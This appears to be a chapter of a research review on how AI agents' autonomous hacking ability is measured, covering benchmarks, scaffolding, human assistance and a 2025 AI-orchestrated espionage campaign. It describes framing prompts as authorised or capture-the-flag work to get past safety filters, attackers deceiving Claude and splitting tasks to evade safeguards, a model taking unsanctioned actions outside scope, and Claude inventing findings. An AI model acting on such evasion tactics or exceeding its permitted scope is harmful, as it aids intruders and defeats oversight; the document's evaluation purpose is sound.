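No test can give an agent only an address, because the agent also needs to know what to do with it. In the 300-server test, the tester's role, the statement that the work is authorised and the request for a reverse shell might each count as guidance.

The statement about authorisation mainly affects the model's willingness to attack. Many models refuse requests that look criminal, and a refusal would show little about their ability. Henke's prompt similarly describes the task as an educational capture-the-flag challenge, partly to get past OpenAI's safety filters. A criminal could type either statement, and neither helps the agent find a flaw in the theatre's ticket application.

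A goal describes the end state, and a method describes a way to reach it. "Obtain a shell" is a goal because it leaves the agent free to attack either service on the theatre's server with any exploit. "Start with the web application" is a method because it specifies what to attack first, even though someone could give that advice without knowing anything about the theatre. AutoPentest's prompt contains both. The agent must provide proof of ordinary user access and then of administrator access, which are goals. It must also concentrate on any web server before other services, which is a method, and a useful one when most practice machines have a vulnerable website.

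The prompt that Luo and colleagues used asks for a "reverse" shell, which specifies which machine should open the connection and so settles a small part of the method. The request also implies that a shell is obtainable, which a real attacker cannot know about a server chosen at random. This hint gives the agent a reason to keep trying after several failures. Researchers could measure the hint's effect by including some servers with no known flaw and telling the agent that a break-in may be impossible.

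An agent can also infer the flaw from its goal if the goal changes from one target to the next. If its only task is to copy a database table, it might reasonably guess that the flaw is SQL injection. CVE-Bench avoids this by giving the agent all eight goals for every application. Luo and colleagues nevertheless criticise it for giving exploitation instructions, citing an order to upload files in a fixed format to a particular port. They seem to have misread the benchmark, because that port belongs to the grading program and the agent uploads the files to prove that it has already obtained them. They have a stronger objection to the details given about the application itself, such as the format in which one program expects its input.

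Limits on what the agent may attack are another kind of instruction, and removing them to make a test purer would be a mistake. OpenAI describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network. The agents also had open internet access, but nobody had told them explicitly what they could do with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in, and the institute thinks the missing instruction may have contributed. Limits can also contain hints. For example, CVE-Bench forbids guessing passwords by brute force, which steers the agent away from an approach that would fail because the important passwords are random.

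### Walkthroughs in the training data

People publish detailed solutions, called walkthroughs, for many practice machines and well-known flaws. These may be in a model's training data, in which case an agent given only an address could already have the other information listed in the table. Henke found that several earlier studies had used machines older than their models' training data. One of these machines was Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable machine from 2012.

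Whether a remembered walkthrough should count as guidance depends on what it covers. A model that remembers how to exploit the program that sells the theatre's tickets has the kind of knowledge any good tester has, and could use it against anyone else who runs that program. Luo and colleagues allow this, since they expect an attacker to recognise vulnerable services partly from prior knowledge. But remembering the solution to a particular practice machine, including its passwords and hidden files, should count as guidance, even though nobody put it in the prompt. A stranger's server doesn't come with a published solution, so a success that depends on one exaggerates what the agent could do elsewhere.

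Henke tried to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o remembered the machines by choosing ones released in November 2023, one month after its training data ended. The model could still remember flaws in the software, because a new machine can contain an old flaw. Henke also checked the agents' web searches by hand for published solutions and found none. A machine's name can also be a clue, because Hack The Box often uses it in the machine's web address.

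Of the 15 flaws Fang and colleagues tested, 11 became public after GPT-4's training data ended. With descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11 and all four of the older ones. Any memory of the older flaws from training made little visible difference, but the descriptions already contained much of what a walkthrough would, and four flaws are too few for a firm comparison.

A more recent result suggests that memory can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen such flaws in training, so it built a new set from flaws published between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on those. The new flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The model also discovered two zero-days,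 which it could not have remembered, during the second test. Both tests measure exploit writing rather than breaking into servers.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, describes a case in which memory clearly helped. The model failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, recalled a different known flaw, and used that to run its own code. This would be just as useful to an intruder as exploiting the assigned flaw, but it is weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar software.

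A cleaner test would compare two models of similar ability whose training data end at different dates. If the model with the later date did much better on flaws made public between those dates, but no better on flaws made public after both, memory would be the likely reason. The agents would also need to work without ready-made exploits for the flaws tested, since a tool like Metasploit can let a model exploit a flaw it has never read about.

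## Tools, ready-made exploits and scaffolding

An agent that uses Metasploit relies on exploits that people have already written and tested. To judge how much of a break-in to credit to the model, we need to know what its tools already provided.

### Four ways to get an exploit

An agent can get an exploit in four ways, and some take much more skill than others. The easiest is to choose a ready-made one. On the theatre's server, the agent would identify the ticket application, search Metasploit for its name, pick an exploit from the results and fill in settings such as the server's address.

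Adapting an exploit takes more understanding. Suppose the only published exploit for the ticket application looks for uploaded files in a certain folder, and the theatre has moved that folder. The agent has to work out why the exploit fails and change its code. If no exploit exists, the agent can write one for the known flaw, starting from a public description or from the fix the software's maker released. It can also look for a new flaw, perhaps in the theatre's up-to-date database, and write an exploit for it.

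Under the working definition, an agent must get a shell and may use tools, so it can qualify without doing any of the harder jobs. If the library has a suitable exploit, as it did for most of the flaws in the 300-server test, the agent only has to choose it. Otherwise, the agent must write an exploit or fail.

### Is choosing an exploit just automation?

People automated attacks long before language models existed, and a sceptic could say that looking up an exploit and running it is more of the same. Some successful runs in the 300-server test fit this description. Qwen2.5-72B, the weakest of the 19 models, broke into a Tier 2 server running Apache Druid, a database program. According to Luo and colleagues, the model scanned the server, used WhatWeb to identify Druid, and searched Metasploit for that name. The search returned two exploits, and the model ran one of them and got a shell.

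Gemini 3 Pro Preview's attack on a flaw newer than its training data was just as short. The model scanned every port and found a service that Nmap could not identify. WhatWeb showed that it was Langflow, Metasploit had an exploit for Langflow, and the exploit worked.

Luo and colleagues correctly describe this flaw as unknown to the model, but it was already public, so it was not a zero-day. The attack does not show that the model could have found the flaw or written the exploit.

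The usual reply to sceptics is that an agent with ready-made exploits must still identify the service, choose the right exploit and recover from errors. The test results support this, because all 19 models had the same exploits but the best got into more than five times as many servers as the worst. Qwen3-235B's attack on CouchDB, for example, depended on what the model learned from its failures. Taking the exploit library away would also make the test less realistic, because real attackers can download Metasploit too.

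But these results do not show how an agent compares with ordinary automation. A short script could search Metasploit for every program name that the scanners report and run every exploit it finds, with a few standard settings. Such a script might do quite well on servers that nobody defends, where a failed attack only wastes time. Luo and colleagues report no test of one, but if it had got into half the servers, it would have done better than most of the 19 models.

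### Writing an exploit for a known flaw

To test whether agents can write exploits, researchers have to withhold ready-made ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 898 tasks based on real flaws. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages) and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with rights the agent should not have. The agent proves it succeeded by reading a flag that it could not otherwise reach.

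Triggering a flaw is much easier than taking control through it. In one V8 task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. The model identified the flaw behind the crash and wrote a script that used it to read memory beyond the permitted limits. It then extended the script to read any of the program's memory, and finally to run a command. The flaw became known in October 2025, after the model's training data ended, so it was probably not repeating a published solution.

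The table shows how many of the 898 tasks each model solved. Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for the main test, including one that places a program at unpredictable memory addresses. They then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Ran code through any flaw | Ran code through the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
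| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 tasks. The AI companies had switched off their misuse safeguards for this research. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

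On 69 tasks, Mythos Preview ran code by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Agents that did this had usually noticed an easier flaw nearby. More rarely, they had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these runs as successes, although finding another flaw is arguably more impressive than exploiting the assigned one. Some of these other flaws may already have been public, since the tasks use old versions of the software.

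Scores have risen since that test. OpenAI reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Mythos Preview scored 17.5% (157 tasks). The test conditions may have differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Scores for exploit writing can also include human help. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 21 of 41 V8 flaws on ExploitBench, but people gave it occasional hints.

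A model can also build an exploit from a security patch, which reveals what the software's maker changed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A model with this skill could still attack a flaw for which Metasploit has no exploit, provided its scaffolding let it run its own code.

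ExploitGym gives the agent a description of the flaw, and the agent has to write the exploit. That description is task-specific guidance, so ExploitGym does not measure autonomous penetration. The agent in the 300-server test has a library of exploits but has to find the flaw itself, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Finding a flaw that nobody planted

Anthropic first assessed Mythos Preview by having it search for zero-days and exploit them, because no public test of exploit writing was hard enough. A search like this produces striking examples but no success rate for comparing models.

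*FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, describes a benchmark in which agents attack real phones, databases and network services. Each challenge sets a starting point and a goal, such as reading a file in a phone's download folder from an app with no special permissions. Irregular does not plant a flaw or suggest a method, and the agent proves success by recovering a hidden value. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw. Irregular marks these separately because they test the ability to write exploits instead of the ability to find flaws.

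Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty ratings are rough. Irregular predicts difficulty before any model attempts a challenge, from factors such as the program's defences and how closely people have already examined its code. The totals also combine challenges that need a new flaw with those that use a known one, so they don't measure the rate of zero-day discovery.

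GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One was in the latest version of a widely used open-source database, where the model's exploit ran code with the database server's rights. If the theatre used this database, an intruder might get in through it even if the ticket application was up to date. In the 300-server test, fully updated services count as secure, an assumption that becomes less safe as models get better at finding flaws. One of OpenAI's two criteria for its "Critical" level of cyber risk is that a model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention.

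Not every success on FrontierCyber would count as autonomous penetration. For instance, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. The flaw is serious, but exploiting it does not produce a shell.

FrontierCyber scores also depend on when the test takes place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) on an earlier version of the benchmark and 15% on the later one. The software under attack changes, and a flaw that one model finds may be public by the time another model runs. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version and at the same time.

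### How much scaffolding adds

Scaffolding is a second kind of help for the model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing five existing systems, including PentestGPT, AutoPT and VulnBot, on the XBOW benchmark of 104 web security exercises. The systems completed between 27% and 39% of the exercises with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5.

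Deng and colleagues conclude that older scaffolding mostly makes up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The gap between systems shrank only from 12 percentage points to 9, which is weak evidence for this. But even the worst system with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best one with GPT-4o.

They then built PentestGPT v2, which gives the model documented interfaces to 38 security tools, a separate record of what it has found, and a planner. The planner estimates the difficulty of each line of attack from signs such as the number of failed attempts, and drops those that look hopeless. Deng and colleagues compared it with four older systems, using three models with and without extended reasoning. With three attempts at each target, the comparison took 10,620 runs. PentestGPT v2 completed up to 91% of the XBOW exercises, while the best older system reached 61%.

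The older systems kept their own tools, so this comparison does not show whether the tools or the planning made the difference. To separate the two effects, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a plain command line and then added one component at a time. They tested it on the XBOW exercises, 13 practice machines and a practice network of five Windows machines.

| Set-up, each row adding to the last | XBOW exercises | Practice machines (of 13) | Machines on the network (of 5) |
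|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Documented tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The model is the same in every row, so the whole 31-point gain on XBOW comes from scaffolding. Changing the model configuration inside PentestGPT v2 made less difference, with scores ranging from 76% to 91%. The documented tools helped most on the short web exercises and made no difference on the network, where an agent has to carry passwords from one machine to the next. Two of the four older systems, also running GPT-5.2, did slightly worse than the plain command line.

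PentestGPT v2 lets its agent look up step-by-step procedures for common attacks, which would break the working definition's ban on guidance. Its planner can also hold the model back. One practice machine, PlayerTwo, ran a game with a communication protocol that had no public documentation. The planner dropped that line of attack after three failed attempts, although it was the way in. Public walkthroughs of the 13 practice machines may have inflated the scores, but the system also completed 10 of 13 newly released machines, which had no walkthroughs, in a live Hack The Box competition in 2025.

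Scaffolding built for general programming can also work well for hacking. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Northwestern University, tested Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, on 120 targets with known flaws. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a standard set of security tools, the agent often obtained a shell, while purpose-built systems rarely got further than finding an exploit.

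The purpose-built systems in that comparison mostly ran OpenAI's small model o4-mini, so both the agent software and the model differed. The Northwestern team therefore tested other pairings. Claude Code with o4-mini never pinpointed a weakness it could exploit, and neither did Sonnet 4.5 inside another general agent, OpenInterpreter, so Claude Code's success depended on the combination of agent and model. With o4-mini, Claude Code did worse than PentestAgent, a purpose-built system that searches online for published exploits and sometimes found one, so specialised scaffolding may still help when the model is weak.

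Even with Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code was inconsistent. It would search Metasploit, switch to the code-sharing site GitHub, download an exploit and then abandon it to write another. The Northwestern team added a planner that tracks what the agent has learned and lists the actions it can take next. A model picks one, and an agent carries it out. With this planner, 88% of attempts ended in a shell. On tasks that Claude Code could also complete alone, the new system took less than half the time and money.

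Sometimes the scaffolding does so much that it is hard to tell whether the model contributed anything. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer against the old practice machine Metasploitable 2. A hand-written controller scanned the machine, ranked its services by how promising they looked and blocked commands it recognised as mistakes. Over three runs, the agent attempted 55 tasks, each a service to break into, and completed six.

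The system succeeded on the same two services every time. One of them gives a shell to anyone who connects, and the controller had ranked it first. You et al. did not test the controller without the model and acknowledge that the controller might have achieved both successes by itself, so their results do not show that the model helped.

### Does a score describe a model or a system?

Luo and colleagues define autonomous penetration as a capability of the model, but a success rate describes the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and time limit. GPT-5.2 completed 54% or 85% of the same exercises depending on what Deng and colleagues built around it, so neither figure measures the model alone.

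We can still learn something about the models from a difference between two scores if everything else stays the same. Luo and colleagues gave all 19 models identical scaffolding, so their results are good evidence about which models do best in that scaffolding. The ranking might change with different scaffolding, since Sonnet 4.5 did very well in one agent and failed completely in another.

Many comparisons change several things at once. In ExploitGym, most models ran in agent software from their own developers, and Mythos Preview also received adjusted instructions. *Big Enough to Break Out* compares an older version of PentestGPT running Kimi K2.5 with a newer one running Claude. The newer system completes attacks the older one does not, but the model, framework, autonomy and memory all differ, so any of them could be the reason.

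The owner of a server can mostly ignore this problem, because an attacker would use the whole system. It matters more to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. A low score may mean only that the scaffolding was poor, and someone else could build better scaffolding after the release. Developers should therefore test a model with the strongest tools and scaffolding they can assemble. They should also run simple scripts with the same tools to find out how many of the break-ins need a model.

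## Assisted hacking and autonomous attack

A model can get help from a person as well as from tools and scaffolding. In assisted hacking, the model advises or does part of the work while a human decides or acts at some steps. The human's role can range from pasting commands into a terminal to directing the whole break-in.

### Who decides and who acts

We can tell an assisted attack from an autonomous one by asking who does each of six jobs. The table shows who does each job in two attacks on the theatre's server.

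| Job | Assisted version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | A person | A person |
| Planning | The model suggests attacking the ticket application, and the person agrees | The agent picks the ticket application |
| Executing | The person types the commands | The agent runs the commands |
| Interpreting results | The person sees why the exploit failed and tells the model | The agent reads the error message |
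| Rescuing a stuck run | The person stops the model from attacking the database for the third time | Nobody: the agent recovers or runs out of time |
| Approving the next step | The person agrees before sending the exploit | Nobody |

Both attacks could end with the same shell and do the theatre the same harm. A person chooses the target in both because the working definition covers only what happens after someone has named a server. The definition doesn't require an agent to pick its own victims, though an agent that did would be more worrying. An attack is assisted if a person does any of the other five jobs while it is under way.

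Those five jobs require very different levels of skill. Almost anyone can paste a command into a terminal, but getting a stalled attack working again may take years of experience. "Human in the loop" can describe either, so it is a poor indication of how much the model did.

### The original PentestGPT

In the first version of PentestGPT, the model advised a human tester, who ran the commands (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The system has three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. The reasoning module keeps a task tree, which outlines what the tester has tried, what worked and what remains to be done. It also picks the next task. The generation module turns that task into commands. After the tester runs them, the parsing module condenses the output for the reasoning module. The tester can also question the plan or change the tree.

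The researchers wanted to measure the models' ability, so they limited what people could contribute. In their first experiments, which tested language models alone, certified penetration testers ran every command exactly as written, even when they saw an obvious mistake, and reported the output without comment. The testers had to use their own knowledge to operate programs with graphical interfaces, and they could adjust a command written for an older version of a tool. The tests of PentestGPT followed the same approach.

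GPT-4 solved five of 13 practice machines without PentestGPT and eight with it. Neither setup solved either of the two hard machines. PentestGPT also made five attempts at each of ten newer Hack The Box machines. It solved five of the machines at least once and succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts.

Deng and colleagues also sorted 195 failed trials of the plain models by cause. The most common cause, with 74 cases, was that the model lost track of earlier results. The person at the keyboard had seen those results and, in ordinary use, could have reminded the model. The scores therefore probably understate what a tester could achieve with PentestGPT. They are also weak evidence of what the model could do alone, since it never had to operate the tools itself.

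### When a person plans

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a person also takes over some of the planning. The benchmark has 33 targets, of which 22 test basic skills and 11 contain real CVEs. The researchers gave GPT-4o a command line on a machine loaded with attack software and compared two versions of an agent.

The autonomous version received the whole task at once. In the assisted version, the agent still ran the commands, but a person split the task into sub-tasks and assigned them one at a time. After each sub-task, the agent wrote a report that the person used to choose the next one. The person could also point out errors. In one example, they told the agent that it had misused a flaw and did not yet have administrator access, and asked it to correct the mistake.

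| Targets | Autonomous agent | Assisted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 basic tasks | 27% | 59% |
| 11 tasks with real CVEs | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 tasks | 21% | 64% |

The assisted agent solved 21 tasks, three times as many as the autonomous one. The difference was largest on the real CVEs. The autonomous agent always found the target machine in these tasks, but it identified the vulnerable application in only 55% of them because it tended to rely on Nmap's description of a service instead of examining the service itself. The assisted agent identified the application and the right exploit in all 11 tasks.

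Human help may not explain the whole gap. After each sub-task, the software cleared everything but the report from the assisted agent's memory, so the model had less irrelevant text to process. Gioacchini and colleagues list this as one of the assisted agent's advantages. The sub-tasks could also contain hints. For example, an instruction to look for a weak system configuration reveals what kind of flaw to expect.

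These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In the 300-server test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke into about 69% of the servers without a human planner or hints. The targets differ too much for a direct comparison, and some AutoPenBench tasks, such as finding a service on a network, don't involve a break-in. But we cannot conclude from a 2024 result that agents still need a person to plan for them.

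### When a person only passes on commands

A person who isn't allowed to plan or correct anything seems to add much less. *APT-Agent* compares its own system with PentestGPT on Metasploitable 2, with both running GPT-4o. The researchers chose seven services on that machine and ran each system ten times against each one. A run succeeded if the system copied a particular file from the machine. APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84.29%), PentestGPT in 13 (18.57%), and Script Kiddie, an older autonomous system, in 34.

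The person using PentestGPT could only copy and paste, or send simple prompts based on its feedback. The researchers counted a run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions. These rules suit measuring how far PentestGPT gets without expert help, but the 18.57% is not the success rate of a tester who uses it as its designers intended.

APT-Agent needed no human to step in partly because its designers had written software to correct the model's mistakes. Models often invent the names of Metasploit exploits. In experiments with parts of the system switched off, 16 of the 53 Metasploit modules the model tried to use did not exist. Where a human tester would look up the right name, APT-Agent replaces the invented name with the closest match from a list of 3,253 real ones, which worked for ten of the 16. With both this correction and its record of earlier commands switched off,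 the system succeeded in only 38 of 70 runs.

APT-Agent therefore meets the working definition's condition on human intervention but violates its ban on guidance. Its designers set its stages in advance and, for some services, gave it a short list of logins to try that included the correct one.

*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how assisted and autonomous systems fail. It covers PentestGPT, whose human operator only ran the commands and returned the output, and two autonomous systems: EnIGMA, built for capture-the-flag tasks, and PentestAgent, one of two systems with that name. Each system attacked 20 targets three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs. None of the runs would count as autonomous penetration, because the systems were given the CVE to exploit.

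The systems reported 132 successes, but the researchers confirmed only 69 of them when they read the records. The table shows the confirmed success rates and how often a failed run included a wrong assumption about the environment, such as that a missing program was installed.

| System | Success, GPT-4.1 | Success, GPT-5.1 | Wrong assumption in failed runs, GPT-4.1 | Wrong assumption in failed runs, GPT-5.1 |
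|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (human types) | 6.7% | 25.0% | 27% | 29% |
| PentestAgent (autonomous) | 10.0% | 31.7% | 80% | 61% |
| EnIGMA (autonomous) | 21.7% | 20.0% | 75% | 69% |

PentestGPT made far fewer wrong assumptions about its environment, which Yu and colleagues attribute partly to the human operator, but it was not more successful overall. In about half of its failed runs, it was wrong about how the flaw applied to the target, for example by attacking the wrong page. In 82% of its failed runs with GPT-5.1, it also repeated something that had already failed. An attentive tester would have noticed the repetition, but the rules did not allow the operator to point it out.

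Yu and colleagues conclude that a human who only executes commands does not correct the model's reasoning about exploits. The evidence for this is mixed. PentestGPT, the system that used such a human, had trouble building a working exploit in about 62% of its failed runs, compared with roughly 90% for the other two systems. The human may have helped a little, or PentestGPT may have gone wrong before it reached that stage. The three systems also differ in their planning, memory and tools, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the human.

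Still, these results are consistent with those from AutoPenBench. Success rose sharply when a person set the sub-tasks and corrected mistakes, but systems in which a person only did the typing performed no better than autonomous ones. A claim that an attack "needed a human" therefore means little unless we know what the human did.

### Six levels and the veto argument

Mayoral-Vilches modelled his six levels of autonomy on the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. He grades a system by which of four jobs it does itself: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (taking measures against the flaws it has found).

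| Level | What the system does itself | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the tester uses no tools at all | None, since this is impossible in practice |
| 1 | Nothing without a human decision | Metasploit |
| 2 | Planning | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Planning, scanning and exploiting in well-defined situations | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | All four jobs, under human oversight | CAI |
| 5 | All four jobs in all conditions, without a human | None |

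CAI, the table's only example of level 4, is his own firm's tool. He also helped to write the PentestGPT paper.

His argument about human vetoes comes from robotics, where an autonomous machine has to sense, decide and act in a closed loop. Having to wait for a human click breaks that loop. He extends this to later reviews because he thinks anyone who can veto a result is part of how the system decides. He therefore counts the staff review of XBOW's 1,060 findings against its claim to full autonomy. XBOW also had automatic checks, such as opening a web page in a browser to see whether the attacker's code ran. He thinks such checks reduce false alarms but cannot replace human judgement, because they are scripted tests that can't settle unfamiliar cases.

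He has a good point about products sold as fully autonomous. If someone has to weed out false findings, the customer or the vendor still needs that person. The argument is much weaker for break-ins. XBOW's staff read each finding after the attack behind it was over. If a similar system obtained a shell on the theatre's server, rejecting its report would not undo the break-in. A person who has to approve the exploit before the agent sends it could prevent the break-in.

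One way to separate these cases is to ask how far each attack would have gone if the person had started the run and then left. XBOW would have finished its attacks, though nobody would have read its reports. An agent that needs approval would have stopped before the exploit. The original PentestGPT would have stopped after suggesting a command, because it relied on a person to run it.

Taken literally, a ban on "any veto point" would also stop most responsible experiments from counting as autonomous. In the 300-server test, the researchers could have switched off the agent's machine at any moment, but an unused off switch does not help the agent break in.

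Level 5 also requires far more than a shell on one server, and an agent at level 3 could meet the working definition. Mayoral-Vilches's conclusion that no level 5 system existed is therefore consistent with the success of all 19 models in the 300-server test.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use a different scale, from 0 to 3, in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. A level 2 system needs approval at critical points, and a level 3 system works from start to finish with "minimal or no human intervention". They place 39 of 47 offensive systems at level 3. VulnBot is at level 3 on both scales, although that is the highest level on their scale and the middle of his.

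The phrase "minimal or no" also combines two cases that the working definition separates, because it counts even one approval during the attack as intervention. Shahriar and colleagues cite the 2024 PentestGPT paper as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous execution, although a person had to carry out every step the system proposed. A level number is therefore of little use without the scale it comes from and a description of what people did.

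### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real attack shows how hard it can be to distinguish assisted hacking from autonomous attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

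The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach more machines, and made the final decisions about which data to take.

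In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack, and Claude broke in and began to explore the internal network. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

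Under the working definition, this was assisted hacking. If the operators had left, Claude would have prepared the exploit and waited for their review. That review took only a few minutes, a tiny share of the labour, but the break-in depended on it, so the share of work a model does cannot show whether an attack was autonomous. Anthropic carefully describes the attack as "largely executed without human intervention".

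The campaign was still much closer to autonomy than the use of PentestGPT in 2024, or than an earlier operation that Anthropic identified in June 2025. In the June operation, the attacker started with access to internal networks through compromised remote connections, and people directed the work throughout.

The attackers could presumably have changed their framework to skip the approvals, but it is less clear whether the campaign would then have worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its reports, so they were interpreting results as well as giving permission. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

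Anthropic also argues that the speed of the operation proves the model was working autonomously. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, several per second. This speed rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. According to Anthropic, the attackers' software kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Some of the planning may therefore have come from routines that people wrote in advance, which would count as guidance under the working definition.

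Outsiders can check very little of this account. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a critical blog post, correctly notes that it contains no IP addresses, domain names, file fingerprints, sample commands or logs. Security companies usually publish such details so that defenders can search their own networks for the same attacker.

The 80% to 90% estimate rests on records that only Anthropic holds, and the company does not explain how it calculated the percentage from them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears, and it uses the same document to argue that defenders need such models. Still, the missing details are not evidence that it invented the campaign.

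A line-by-line commentary on another blog, mbgsec (2025), criticizes Anthropic for treating everyone who gets around its safeguards as malicious, and raises concerns that the company can read its users' conversations. These are reasonable complaints about privacy, but they don't bear on how autonomous the attack was.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers similar operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. To tell whether such an attack was autonomous, outsiders need to know what people had to approve or correct before it could continue.

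## What a human-led test does beyond gaining access

In human-led testing, a professional plans and directs the test and is accountable for it afterwards. The client mainly wants to know what to fix, and breaking in is one way to find out. An agent that can take over a server without help may therefore still be a poor penetration tester.

### Permission, scope and care

A professional tester gets written permission before touching any system. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for NIST, describes a planning phase in which the client's managers approve the test and someone documents their approval. The two sides also agree on the scope, the list of systems the tester may attack. The tester should then check that every public address on the list belongs to the client, because one wrong digit might lead the tester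 to break into a stranger's server.

NIST describes rules of engagement as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties establish before a test starts. They cover which systems the tester may attack and how. The theatre might forbid any testing on the day its Christmas tickets go on sale, or rule out attacks likely to crash the ticket application. It would also have to decide whether the tester may ring the box office and pose as IT support. Many professional tests include this kind of deception, called social engineering, but only if the client wants it.

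Even an experienced tester can damage a live system. Scarfone and colleagues suggest working outside business hours, or on a copy of the system that holds invented customer data. A copy is safer, but it usually differs from the original, so the tester may miss flaws. The client can also ask the tester to stop before any step that would do damage.

### Coverage, judgement and the report

The owner of a system wants to know every way in, even though an intruder needs only one. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that a test reproduce both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including attacks by a dishonest administrator. A test can also show whether the owner's staff notice an attack and respond well.

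The tester then has to judge how much each weakness matters to the business. A flaw that exposes customers' addresses is probably more urgent for the theatre than one that reveals which version of a program the theatre runs. The final report lists the weaknesses, rates their risk and explains how to fix them. It should also identify underlying causes. Updating the ticket application would fix the known flaw, but if updates are nobody's job, the theatre will have the same problem again in three years. After the theatre makes its repairs, a second test can confirm that they worked.

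An agent that gets a shell through the ticket application in ten minutes and then stops has met the working definition. But it has not reported that the database is open to the internet, and it cannot tell the theatre what to fix first. The 300-server test did not reward agents for doing more, nor did it penalize them for crashing a service on the way in.

A good test can also end without a shell. The tester might confirm that the theatre's version of the ticket application has the flaw, then choose not to exploit it because doing so could halt sales. If the theatre had kept all its software up to date, the tester might find no way in, and a report on what they tried would still be useful. Both tests would count as failures under the working definition.

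### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave agents and people the same job on a large research university's computer science network, which was in daily use and had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. The professionals had a list of permitted network ranges and a student-level account, so this was not a black-box test. The researchers told them to work as they would for a client and to avoid destructive actions.

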